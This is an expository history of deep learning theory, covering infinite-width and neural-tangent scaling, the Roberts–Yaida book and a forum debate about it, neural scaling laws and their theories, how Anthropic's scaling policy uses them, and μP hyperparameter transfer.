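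The results for language were weaker. On a model with 405 million weights, the standard approach performed slightly better, although neural-tangent scaling tolerated low learning rates better. On a model with 2.7 billion weights, neural-tangent scaling learned faster at first, but the researchers had not tuned either run and stopped both after 15,000 of the planned 200,000 steps to save computation. They called the language results "encouraging anecdata", which seems fair. *Don't be lazy* (2025), a paper on training deep transformers efficiently, cites the calculation.

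### Emily Dinan's work on dialogue safety

Emily Dinan, the first author of the transformer paper, has a more direct link to safety than anyone else discussed here. Dinan had worked for years on preventing chatbots from producing or encouraging abuse. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), written with Samuel Humeau, Bharath Chintagunta and Jason Weston, describes how to make systems that detect offensive language robust against people who try to defeat them. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) offered tools for measuring how often a chatbot gives unsafe replies, including a list of offensive words, a trained classifier and a commercial service for scoring toxic text. Their results largely differed, and very few replies counted as unsafe under all of them.

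Neither line of work seems to have influenced the other. Dinan and colleagues motivated the transformer paper with better scaling and stability, and didn't test whether their settings made a model's replies safer. The paper lists its authors alphabetically, so their order doesn't indicate a safety purpose. Counting offensive replies also doesn't require a theory of wide networks. The two lines of work did share people and a model. Dinan thanked Stephen Roller and Kurt Shuster for advice on R2C2, the larger language model in the experiments, and the references in *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety* (2023) list both among Dinan's co-authors on an earlier chatbot paper, *Wizard of Wikipedia*.

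### The debate on the Alignment Forum

Readers of the forum already knew the main objection to infinite-width theory, which an earlier post had stated in its title, *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*. On 6 October 2022 the contributor jylin04 argued that Roberts and Yaida's book had overcome this objection and deserved alignment researchers' attention. Jylin04 had condensed the 400-page book into eight pages, and Roberts and Yaida had commented on a draft of the post.

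Predictions of when AI will transform the economy often assume that existing methods will keep improving as they are scaled up. Jylin04 cited a well-known report by Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts assumed that the algorithms of 2020 could transform the economy. Jylin04 argued that researchers who treat networks as black boxes have no principled way to test such an assumption, but that a theory identifying which functions a realistic network learns, out of all those it could represent, might offer one. Jylin04 thought the book already ruled out the idea that plain feedforward networks could scale to human-level general intelligence.

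This is the weakest part of the case. The book's theory describes how a trained network's outputs depend on its architecture, data and learning algorithm. Drawing conclusions about general intelligence from it would also require knowing which functions intelligence needs, and nobody knows that. Jylin04 also admitted that the claim about plain networks was close to a straw man. The important forecasts concerned other architectures, especially transformers, for which no one had worked out the finite-width theory.

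The argument about interpretability was better. Researchers who want to explain a trained network first have to decide which parts to explain. Many had looked at single neurons, but some neurons clearly don't stand for just one thing. The book rewrites a trained network as a regression with features that depend on the data, and jylin04 suggested that these effective features might be more natural units to study. Researchers could test this by searching for the inputs that most strongly activate an effective feature, as others had done for neurons.

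Jylin04 also recognized the main obstacle, which is that a network has about as many effective features as weights. For GPT-3 that means 175 billion, far more than the number of neurons. A first experiment would need a very small network or a good way of choosing which features to examine. The features might also mean nothing to a person, since they come from a mathematical expansion rather than a search for understandable concepts.

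Jylin04 also compared interpretability to reading a program in an unknown language. Most researchers study what a particular trained model does, which is like reading one program. A theory that covers a whole architecture, whatever the data, might describe the language. The comparison is a good reason to think the two kinds of work could complement each other, but it doesn't show that the book's equations describe the language correctly.

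A commenter objected that the results came from a bad choice of parametrization. Under neural-tangent scaling, a network of fixed depth eventually stops learning features as its width grows. Under μP, an alternative scaling, it keeps learning them, and engineers can tune settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one. On this view, training with neural-tangent scaling is "shooting yourself in the foot", and the depth-to-width ratio measures how much harm it does.

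The commenter was right that the scaling rule causes the loss of feature learning at infinite width, but that doesn't mean the book is about a mistake nobody should make. Every real network is finite, and a finite network learns features under either rule. Roberts made this point in reply and added that neural-tangent scaling also preserves feature learning in the infinite limit if depth grows in proportion to width. Yaida's paper, released a few days later, supports him.

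Roberts also argued that the book's parametrization is close to common practice, so someone who wants to describe what engineers do should study it whether or not it is the best choice. This is only partly true, because common initializations shrink the variance of hidden weights roughly as neural-tangent scaling requires, but common learning rates do not follow that scaling. Yaida wrote in his own paper that practitioners systematically followed neither rule. When Dinan and colleagues applied neural-tangent scaling to language models the next year, they had to raise the initial variance of the word weights from 0.0004 to 1 and the relative learning rates of the word and position weights more than a thousandfold.

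The commenter then objected that the expansion is most accurate near the infinite-width limit, where the network learns few features, while alignment researchers worry about systems that learn rich representations. The theory would become more reliable only "in proportion to how much I'm crippling its learning capabilities". In a joint reply, Roberts and Yaida accepted that a smaller depth-to-width ratio means less feature learning, but said that successful networks, including GPT-3, have ratios of about 0.01 and at most 0.1. They added that raising the ratio eventually stops helping, because differences between seeds also grow, and that this holds under μP as well.

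The dispute was over whether the first correction captures what practical networks learn. Their answer shows only that these networks are wide compared with their depth, and that there are good reasons for this. To show that it does, someone would have to calculate the correction for a transformer and compare the result with a trained one. The commenter's argument also has a gap, since a network with a small depth-to-width ratio can still perform well if the task needs only a small change in its features.

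Finally, Roberts wrote that a person interested in safety might be the one making a mistake by using μP, since the book's tools fail under it. In their joint reply, he and Yaida wrote more carefully that even if μP turned out to be better for every task, it would be very hard to analyse, which might be a problem for safety and interpretability. They left the question of which rule performs better to experiment.

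Neural-tangent scaling is easier to analyse, which is a good reason to study it first, as physicists begin with simple models. The two authors said they were offering a solvable model of feature learning from which general principles might carry over. Ease of analysis is a much weaker reason to expect safer systems. Developers choose a parametrization for performance and cost, and if they choose μP, researchers will have to understand networks trained with μP. Ease of analysis would matter directly for safety only if developers accepted worse performance in return for it, and they would first have to learn something useful about a model's behaviour from the theory.

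Roberts and Yaida said they would be glad to explore links with interpretability. One reader offered to help but was stuck around page 93, trying to re-derive an equation while writing software for the more tedious algebra. In another comment on the site, Roberts (as danroberts) wrote that it "might perhaps be tractable" to apply the book's tools directly to transformers and large language models.

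The 2023 transformer paper was a step in that direction, but it leaves out the finite-width corrections and so has no effective features to examine. No published interpretability study seems to have run the experiment jylin04 proposed or used the book's features in any other way. The finite-width theory also seems to have made less of an impression on the forum's readers than the simpler theory it was meant to replace. In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, an April 2026 post on the related site LessWrong, the writer attributed much of their low opinion of this research to the neural tangent kernel and Gaussian process papers.

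## Scaling laws, from physicists' measurements to safety policy, 2018–2026

Whereas Roberts and Yaida tried to derive a network's behaviour from its equations, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and their colleagues at OpenAI trained many models, looked for simple formulas that fitted the results, and left most of the explaining for later. Kaplan belonged to the physics department at Johns Hopkins University and started working on AI in about 2018, according to the slides for *Human Level AI by 2030*, a talk hosted by the physics laboratory CERN. McCandlish started in AI as an OpenAI Fellow. Both worked with Dario Amodei, the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, who had moved from Google Brain to OpenAI.

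### How large a batch is worth using

Computing the gradient from every training example at every step would be too slow, so engineers estimate it from a random batch. They can shorten training by spreading a larger batch over more processors, but beyond some size the extra examples hardly help. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei estimated that size in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018).

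Let G be the true gradient, averaged over all possible examples. A batch of B examples gives G plus random noise, and the variance of the noise is proportional to 1/B. After a step of size ε along this noisy gradient, the loss is on average about

L − ε|G|² + ½ε²(c + s/B)

The middle term is the progress from moving downhill. The last term is the cost of overshooting, where c depends on how sharply the loss curves along the true gradient and s on how sharply it curves in the directions of the noise. With the best choice of ε, the loss improves by

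ΔL = ΔLₘₐₓ / (1 + B*/B)

where B* = s/c is the gradient noise scale. If the loss curves equally in all directions, B* is simply the variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared length of G. It is a ratio of noise to signal, and engineers can measure it during a training run at almost no extra cost.

Doubling the batch size B nearly doubles the progress per step when B is much smaller than B*, but mostly wastes computation when B is much larger. The critical batch size is about B* averaged over the run.

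| Batch size, relative to the critical size | Steps needed, relative to the minimum | Examples needed, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

McCandlish and colleagues admitted that the derivation rests on "many unfounded assumptions", but across eight tasks the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about an order of magnitude. That size ranged from tens of thousands of images for recognizing photographs to millions of game moments for playing the video game Dota 2. It also grew during training, because the true gradient shrinks as the model improves. The argument is in a physicist's style, but it needs only a quadratic approximation to the loss and doesn't assume a wide network.

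### The laws of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss of a language model depends on its size, its training data and the computation spent on it. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A scaling law for it usually has the form

L(x) = L∞ + A/xᵅ

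where x is the amount of data, for example. The constant L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains because nobody can predict text perfectly, and the second term is the reducible loss. If the exponent α is 0.1, ten times the data multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79, which is a cut of about 21%. Halving it takes 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times the data.

The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary and positions, and the datasets had between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Each trend below holds when the other quantities are not the bottleneck.

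| What grows | Exponent | Fall in loss for ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% |
| Training data | 0.095 | 20% |
| Computation, used as efficiently as possible | 0.050 | 11% |

Kaplan and colleagues left out the constant L∞, although they knew the trends had to level off eventually. This affects how their exponents compare with later ones, because adding a constant to a power law makes it look flatter.

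The critical batch size helps explain the exponent for computation. The computation in a training run is proportional to the number of parameters times the batch size times the number of steps. To reach a lower loss L, each of these has to grow as a power of 1/L, with exponents of 1/0.076 for parameters, 1/0.21 for the critical batch size and 1/0.76 for steps. These exponents add up to about 19.2, so the loss should fall as computation grows with an exponent of 1/19.2, or 0.052, compared with a measured value of 0.050.

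The same formulas implied that engineers with ten times the computation should make the model 5.4 times larger and the batches 1.7 times larger, but barely increase the number of steps. Hoffmann and colleagues revised this advice in 2022 using a family of models called Chinchilla, and recommended increasing parameters and data in equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had themselves noticed that their laws contradicted one another at about a trillion parameters, so at least one had to fail by that size.

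A model's shape had little effect on its loss. A network with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600, although their depth-to-width ratios differ by a factor of more than 20. Roberts and Yaida later argued that there is a best ratio. That can still be true, but for language models, missing it raises the loss only slightly.

Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, and hoped that someone would find the "statistical mechanics" underlying them. They had no solid theoretical explanation for any of the laws, and said in one sentence that expansions around infinite width might prove useful. The theorists at Google therefore can't take credit for the measurements, although Kaplan and colleagues thanked one of them, Ethan Dyer, for discussions and feedback on drafts.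 They also thanked several people who worked on safety, including Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Chris Olah.

### Four regimes

Kaplan then worked on an explanation with a student from the same department. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that the exponent depends on how many dimensions the data really have. The next year they joined three of Google's theorists, Yasaman Bahri, Dyer and Jaehoon Lee. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, separated four cases:

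| What grows | What limits the model | Name | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A small, fixed model | Variance-limited | 1 |
| Width | A small, fixed dataset | Variance-limited | 1 |
| Data | Only the data, because the model is very large | Resolution-limited | Proportional to 1/d |
| Parameters | Only the model, because data are plentiful | Resolution-limited | Proportional to 1/d |

Here d is the dimension of the data manifold, the smooth surface on which the data are assumed to lie. A photograph has thousands of pixel values, but if forty quantities were enough to describe any realistic photograph, d would be 40.

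The exponent of 1 comes from averaging. When a small model trains on D examples, its training loss and final weights differ from their values with unlimited data by random amounts of typical size 1/√D. Positive and negative deviations cancel on average, leaving an effect proportional to their square, so the loss approaches its limiting value as 1/D. The same argument applies to width. The predictions of a network of width n vary around those of the infinitely wide network with a variance of 1/n, as Dyer and Gur-Ari had calculated with their diagrams, so the loss approaches its infinite-width value as 1/n. The argument requires only that the limit exists and that the loss changes smoothly near it, so the details of the data don't matter.

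The other two cases depend on the distance between a new input and the nearest training example. On a line, doubling the number of examples halves the typical distance. On a surface this takes four times as many, and in d dimensions it takes 2ᵈ times as many, so the distance shrinks as D^(−1/d). If the model effectively draws straight lines between its training examples, its error at a new point is proportional to the square of the distance, and the squared error to the fourth power. This gives

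reducible loss ∝ D^(−4/d)

With 40 dimensions the exponent is 0.1, the value in the example above. The same argument applies to the number of parameters if each parameter lets the model fit one more small region of the surface. Bahri and colleagues proved only the weaker claim that the loss falls at least as fast as D^(−1/d). Getting to 4/d requires assuming that real networks do about as well as smooth interpolation allows and no better.

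They also solved a case in which all four regimes appear, using the kernels of linear models, a class that includes infinitely wide networks. A kernel splits the error into modes, as in the theory of the neural tangent kernel. If the eigenvalue of mode i is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), a model with D examples learns roughly the first D modes, and the remaining modes contribute a loss proportional to D^(−α). Parameters and examples are interchangeable in this calculation, so both have the same exponent. Smoother kernels and lower-dimensional data make the eigenvalues fall faster, so the exponent again depends on d.

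### How well the predictions held up

The most direct tests used random "teacher" networks to label artificial data, so that the researchers could set d. The scaling exponents of other networks trained on those labels closely matched 4/d.

The exponent of 1 also held on real data, for several architectures, datasets and loss functions, but only in conditions unlike those in which companies train models. Bahri and colleagues observed it for dataset size by training models with about a thousand parameters on far more examples than parameters. They observed it for width by training very wide networks on about a hundred examples and subtracting the loss of the infinitely wide network.

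The evidence was weaker for the resolution-limited regimes, which are closer to practice. For ordinary image datasets, the relation between measured dimension and exponent was unclear. Two other experiments supported the general idea that the inputs set the exponent. Grouping the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer, broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the CIFAR-10 images changed it considerably.

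*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) calls every power law with an exponent of 1 "trivial". It also corrects the division of scaling into four separate regimes, at least for linear models, by showing that resolution-limited and variance-limited scaling occur together. In any given setting, the bottleneck resource has a resolution-limited exponent and the other resource has a variance-limited one. On this reading, the part of the theory that relies most directly on infinite width describes the resource that matters less.

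Researchers use the categories to interpret new models. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) measured exponents of about 1 for model size and 0.54 for data, and concluded that more data would help its chemistry models most. But Bahri and colleagues predict an exponent of 1 for a deep network's width, not its parameter count. Parameter count grows as the square of width, so the exponent for parameters should be 0.5, unless the network behaves like a linear model, as the chemistry paper suggests.

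### The theory of exponents in 2026

Dimension is hard to define for language, and according to *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025), it was still unclear how such theories carry over to language models. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues replaced the dimension with two quantities measurable in text in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026). Surya Ganguli, who had worked with Google's theorists on signal propagation, was one of the four authors.

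Their argument starts from the fact that words far apart in a text are less strongly related. Suppose that the correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^(−β). An estimate from P training tokens has random noise of about 1/√P, so a model can detect the correlation only up to the distance at which it sinks below the noise. That distance grows as P^(1/(2β)). Suppose also that knowing the previous n tokens brings the best possible loss to within n^(−γ) of its floor. Combining the two gives

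reducible loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, giving a predicted exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. The exponents measured for transformers trained from scratch on each dataset agreed with these predictions within the margins of error, and the researchers had not adjusted anything to fit the loss curves.

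This is the best quantitative success so far, but it has limits. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models, not from the text alone, although several architectures gave consistent values. The usable distance in their experiments was a few tens of tokens, whereas current models can read more than 100,000. They also assume that a model quickly learns to use whatever context it can detect, and they expect this assumption to fail for kernel methods. They therefore think theories with a fixed kernel, including the simplest infinite-width limit, offer "limited guidance" for language models, which learn features.

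Liu and Gore argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) that the data hardly affect the exponents. In their account, softmax, the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities, makes the loss fall as training time grows, with an exponent of 1/3. The loss also has a part proportional to 1/width, because a model stores more features than it has dimensions and these features interfere with one another. Another part is proportional to 1/depth, because layers average out one another's errors. A transformer's parameter count is proportional to width² times depth, so if its shape stays the same, width and depth both grow as the cube root of the parameter count. This gives an exponent of 1/3 for model size and, when data and parameters grow together, 1/6 for computation.

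The Chinchilla experiments are compatible with this, since the original analysis gave an exponent of 0.28 for data and a later replication gave 0.37. Liu and Gore also estimate that the best transformers are about 64 times as wide as they are deep, and that any ratio from 20 to 180 increases the reducible loss by less than 5%. GPT-3's ratio of 128 is within that range.

The two theories disagree about whether the exponent should vary between datasets. They may apply to different situations, because Cagnetta and colleagues studied models limited only by the amount of text, while Liu and Gore consider models that see fresh text at every step. A third approach, *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025), derives scaling from word frequencies but does not explain why the information in language follows a power law. Simon and colleagues still list predicting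 scaling laws among the field's open problems. Engineers can use the laws anyway, since they can measure the exponents on small models.

### Why predictable scaling worried its discoverers

Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei and Tom Brown, who also co-wrote the 2020 paper, were among the founders of Anthropic, an AI company that presents itself as focused on safety. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), several of its founders had shown in 2019 that making AI systems larger and training them on more data made them "smarter in a predictable way". The company reasoned that very capable systems might arrive within a decade, because the computation used for the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year and more computation reliably improves models. It considered safety research urgent because nobody yet knew how to make such systems behave well. Kaplan used almost the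 same words to open a section on safety risks in a statement published on a US Senate website.

The argument goes further than the measurements. At an exponent of 0.05, ten times the computation lowers the loss by 11%, but the scaling laws don't specify what a model with 11% less loss can do. Predicting human-level ability also requires evidence of how earlier reductions in loss changed what models could do. Anthropic pointed to such changes, including progress in logical reasoning.

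The same results also encouraged companies to build larger models. Anthropic says the scaling-law team led the effort to train GPT-3, which was "justified in part by these results". It acknowledges that research motivated by safety could speed up the release of dangerous systems, but argues that some safety problems appear only in large models.

The theoretical follow-up also had a thin connection to safety. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, partly supported Kaplan and Sharma during the 2021 project. The paper discusses how to measure progress in machine learning but does not discuss safety.

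### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

For safety, the average loss matters less than whether a model can do something specific, such as help make a weapon. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in the loss might hide sudden changes in ability. They compared the loss to economic growth, which can be smooth without indicating which technologies will appear. In its 2023 document, Anthropic argued that progress is predictable but also warned that large models show "sudden, unpredictable changes".

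A smooth average loss can hide a large improvement on rare tokens. Suppose one token in a million depends on some dangerous piece of knowledge, and the probability a model gives the right token rises from 10% to 90%. The loss on that token falls by about 2.2, but the average loss falls by only 0.0000022, far too little to notice on a scaling curve.

One reply is that some jumps come from the way people score a task. A problem might take ten steps, all of which have to be right. If the chance of getting each step right rises steadily from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99%, the chance of solving the whole problem rises from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 90%. The ability seems to appear suddenly, but someone who scored the individual steps would have expected it. This is a good reason to use finer measurements, but they help only if researchers know in advance which task to watch and can break it into steps that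 smaller models sometimes get right. The jump can also still be dangerous however it is measured, because someone building a weapon needs to get all ten steps right.

Experiments by Cagnetta and colleagues offer some recent evidence for both sides. The overall loss followed a smooth power law, but when the researchers separated it by the amount of context available, predictions started to benefit from longer contexts only after the training data passed a threshold. These thresholds were predictable. On TinyStories, a model needs about 58 times as much data to use a context ten times as long. A smooth total can therefore consist of parts that improve at different times. Theorists can calculate those times in a simple case, but nobody has a comparable formula for dangerous abilities.

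### What safety policies use

Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. The policy ties safety measures to what models can do, and its later versions show which parts of it use scaling laws.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full assessment of a new model if it represented a fourfold or greater increase in "effective compute", a scaling measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra computation. At Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for computation, a fourfold increase lowers the loss by about 7%, so the trigger was fairly sensitive. The policy also required a full assessment once six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. It measured these improvements in calendar time because the company had no metric for their effect, and a scaling law for the original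 training run doesn't capture them.

The policy's thresholds were abilities, such as being able to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company tested the model for this ability, and the policy contained no formula for predicting it from loss or computation.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026 and keeps this approach. It calls for strong arguments, supported by evaluations, that a model is safe. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

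Scaling has a larger role in the policy's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its normal rate and automation is a plausible cause. In the policy's example, computation and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, for a factor of 81. To apply this test, the company has to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without help from AI, which requires a measured past trend but no theory of why the trend exists.

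GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company frameworks like Anthropic's policy served as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act.

Safety researchers took mainly terminology from the theorists' explanation of scaling. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a long research agenda, borrows the terms "variance-limited" and "resolution-limited" from Bahri and colleagues. It describes the variance-limited regime as better understood but "of limited relevance", because companies keep increasing both data and model size. It identifies at least three competing explanations for the resolution-limited regime, and lists the causes of scaling laws among the things safety researchers still need to understand.

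## Width scaling and hyperparameter transfer, 2019–2026

A developer can use a scaling law to choose a model's size and estimate its loss before training. The estimate is accurate only if the training settings suit the model, and in an ordinary network the best learning rate changes with width. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues measured this change in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), a paper from Microsoft and OpenAI. They trained a ReLU network on CIFAR-10 at several widths, and the best learning rate shifted about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192. At the narrowest network's best rate, the widest performed very badly or failed to train.

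Hyperparameter transfer lets engineers avoid tuning a large model directly. They build the model according to μP, tune a small version, and copy the settings to the large one. This is the clearest case of physics-style theory changing how people train models. μP came out of a search for infinitely wide networks that still learn features. That search began with networks of one hidden layer.

### A limit in which the neurons move

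In the neural tangent limit, each weight moves less and less as the network widens, so the features stay as they were. The small network that illustrated this had the output f = (1/√n) Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ. The mean-field limit starts from a slightly different formula, which divides by n instead:

f = (1/n) Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ

To compensate, the learning rate grows in proportion to n. Suppose n is 10,000, the target is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1n. The output starts very close to zero. Its slope with respect to wⱼ is aⱼ/n, so one step moves wⱼ by 0.1aⱼ, or typically about 0.1, and the output rises to about 0.2. The step removes a fifth of the error, as in the neural tangent version, but each weight moves about a hundred times as far. The factors of n cancel, so the weights in a network of ten million neurons would move by the same amount.

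Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, worked out what happens to such a network during training. Three other groups published similar analyses a month later. Mei and colleagues, who were at Stanford, began by multiplying out the average squared error R. If θᵢ stands for all the weights of neuron i, then

R = R₀ + (2/n) Σᵢ V(θᵢ) + (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ U(θᵢ, θⱼ)

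where R₀ is the error of a network that always outputs zero. V is low for a neuron whose activity matches the targets, and U is high for two neurons that respond alike. A physicist would recognize a gas. Each neuron is a particle whose position is its list of weights, V is an outside force that acts on every particle, and U is a force between pairs.

A large gas can be described by its density, without tracking each particle. Mei and colleagues treated the neurons in a network the same way and proved that their density obeys a partial differential equation when the network is wide and the training steps are small. The width does not appear in the equation, so adding neurons beyond a certain number changes neither the result of training nor the number of steps needed to reach it.

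Training doesn't always find the best network, even though the error has no false minima as a function of the density. Neurons move gradually and can't jump, so if they form two separate groups, for example, training may be unable to move any of them across the gap even when that would reduce the error. Mei and colleagues showed that adding a little random noise to every step and penalizing large weights solves this problem in theory, and that the number of steps needed still doesn't depend on the width.

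Mei and colleagues tested the equation on networks of 800 neurons trained to tell apart two clouds of points in 40 dimensions. The clouds had the same centre but different spreads, so no direction was special and only the length of each neuron's list of weights mattered. The distribution of these lengths closely matched the prediction throughout training. They called their examples unrealistic, since they had chosen them to make the calculation possible.

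The gas picture was harder to extend to deeper networks. It works with one hidden layer because every neuron has its own weights. A weight between two hidden layers belongs to a neuron on each side, so the neurons are no longer separate particles. Several groups proposed deep versions of the limit, but according to *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, none of them covered the ordinary random initialization. In some versions, the initial weights between hidden layers were so small that the network would never learn anything.

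### Tensor Programs

Yang solved this with a method originally meant for a different problem. Theorists were deriving the variance recursion and its relatives separately for each type of network. In Yang (2019), *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing*, he showed how to derive them all at once. The method begins by writing a network's calculation as a list of simple instructions, which Yang called a tensor program. In its later form there are three kinds:

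- multiply a list of n numbers by a random n × n matrix;
- apply a function to each number in a list, or to matching numbers in several lists;
- take an average over a list.

When n is large, the numbers in any list behave like independent draws from one distribution. Yang's main theorem gives a rule for computing the distribution of each instruction's output from the distributions of its inputs. A researcher can therefore find the infinite-width limit of a new architecture by writing it as a program and applying the rules line by line.

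The first rule has a complication, because training uses the same weights twice. Signals pass forwards through a matrix W, and gradients pass backwards through its transpose Wᵀ, which contains the same numbers with rows and columns exchanged. Suppose a program multiplies a list z by Wᵀ and then by W, and the weights have variance 1/n. The i-th number in the result is

(WWᵀz)ᵢ = zᵢ Σₖ Wᵢₖ² + (terms that multiply two different weights)

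The sum of n squared weights is close to 1, and the remaining terms add up to Gaussian noise, so the result is zᵢ plus that noise. If the second matrix were an independent random matrix, only the noise would be left.

In 2016, Schoenholz and colleagues had treated the two matrices as independent. Yang proved that this shortcut gives the right gradients in a fully connected network if the last layer's weights are independent of the others and average zero. It gives wrong gradients for some other networks, such as one that ends by averaging all its neurons. The proof adapts a technique that the mathematician Erwin Bolthausen had used on spin glasses, which are magnets with disordered interactions.

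The 2019 paper extended the Gaussian process result to convolutional, residual, attention and recurrent networks. It also extended the neural tangent kernel at initialization to versions of these networks without batch normalization. Yang let all the layers widen together, whereas Jacot and colleagues had made them infinitely wide one after another. To check the theory, Yang calculated how gradients shrink or grow over twenty steps of a recurrent network with 1,000 neurons. The predicted curve completely covered the measured averages in the plot.

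In April 2019, two months after the paper appeared, it became clear that the method could also handle training. A training step consists of the same kinds of instruction as the network itself, so one can write an entire training run as a single tensor program and take its infinite-width limit. Because the first paper was so hard to read, Yang wrote three easier papers on the foundations before publishing this result.

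Yang and Hu then used the method to classify every parametrization in which the weights' multipliers, their initial size and the learning rate change as powers of the width. Some of these make the signals blow up, and others leave the network's output unchanged by training. Yang and Hu proved that under any of the rest, an infinitely wide network either learns features or follows a fixed kernel during training, as in the neural tangent kernel limit, but not both. The standard parametrization in common software gives fixed-kernel training once its learning rate is low enough to prevent a blow-up.

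μP is the rule under which every layer's weights change as much as they can without a blow-up. For a single hidden layer it is the same as the mean-field limit, so it extends that limit to deep networks with ordinary random weights. Yang and Hu tested it on Word2Vec, scoring the learned word lists on analogies such as which word relates to "queen" as "man" relates to "woman". On one dataset, the infinitely wide μP network got 43.3% right and an ordinary network of width 1,024 got 42.6%. The neural tangent limit got none. The result supports μP as a description of feature learning, although these networks had only one hidden layer and no activation function.

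Yang and Hu thanked the Google theorists Yasaman Bahri, Jaehoon Lee, Roman Novak, Samuel Schoenholz and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein for discussion and feedback. They also thanked Song Mei.

### Why the learning rate falls with width

The main rule of μP follows from how a neuron adds up its inputs. A hidden neuron receives n signals, each of size about 1, and multiplies each by a weight. The initial weights are random, so positive and negative products mostly cancel, and n products of size s add up to only about s√n. Initial weights of size 1/√n therefore give a sum of size about 1 at any width. μP keeps this usual initialization for hidden layers.

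Learned weight changes add up rather than cancel. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the signal it multiplies, so weights on positive signals move in one direction and weights on negative signals move in the other. When the network next receives a similar input, the products of weight changes and signals nearly all have the same sign, so n products of size s add up to about sn.

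Engineers usually train language models with Adam, an algorithm that divides each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent typical size. Each weight then moves by roughly the learning rate η at every step, whether its gradient is large or small. Therefore

change in the neuron's sum ≈ ηn

and to keep this change the same at every width, η has to fall as 1/n. With a learning rate of 0.001, a step changes the sum by about 0.26 when the width is 256. At a width of 4,096 the change would be about 4.1, several times the size of the original signal. Dividing the learning rate by 16 brings it back to 0.26.

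The first layer of a language model, called the embedding, looks up a list of n numbers for each token rather than adding up n terms. A change to one of these numbers affects only that number, so the embedding's learning rate should not depend on width.

The output layer does add up n terms, and it needs a further correction. Gradients reach the last hidden layer through the output weights, so training changes that layer in directions that depend on those weights. The changes may therefore be correlated with the initial output weights, in which case the sum of their products grows like n instead of √n. To prevent the output from blowing up, μP gives the initial output weights a size of 1/n instead of 1/√n. The table shows how each setting changes when the width rises from 256 to 4,096.

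| Setting, with Adam | Standard parametrization | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding learning rate | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Hidden-layer learning rate | Unchanged | Divided by 16 |
| Output-layer learning rate | Unchanged | Divided by 16 |
| Variance of initial hidden weights | Divided by 16 | Divided by 16 |
| Variance of initial output weights | Divided by 16 | Divided by 256 |

The same reasoning applies to attention. A transformer compares two positions in a text by multiplying two lists of d numbers and adding up the products. If the lists are random, the total grows as √d, so engineers normally divide it by √d. Training makes the lists correlated, so the total grows as d instead, and μP therefore divides by d.

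In the standard parametrization, engineers can lower the single learning rate by hand when they widen a model. But a rate low enough for the hidden layers of a very wide model is too low for its embedding, which then hardly learns. This explains why, in one experiment in *Tensor Programs V*, the widest transformer did better under μP than under the standard parametrization even with the learning rate tuned for both.

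### The tests on BERT and GPT-3

Yang writes on his homepage that he and his colleagues had finished most of the basic tuning experiments before he started writing the second numbered Tensor Programs paper. He says he finished the next few papers to provide enough theory to publish those experiments.

One test used a machine translation model with 40 million parameters and a smaller version a quarter as wide. For the same amount of computation, the researchers could try 64 combinations of settings on the small model or five on the large one. They repeated the search 25 times. Transferring settings from the small model gave a median translation score of 35.3, compared with 35.0 for tuning the large model directly. The 25th percentile was 35.3 with transfer and 33.6 with direct tuning, so an unlucky search hurt direct tuning much more. Training failed when they copied settings between models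 built with the standard parametrization.

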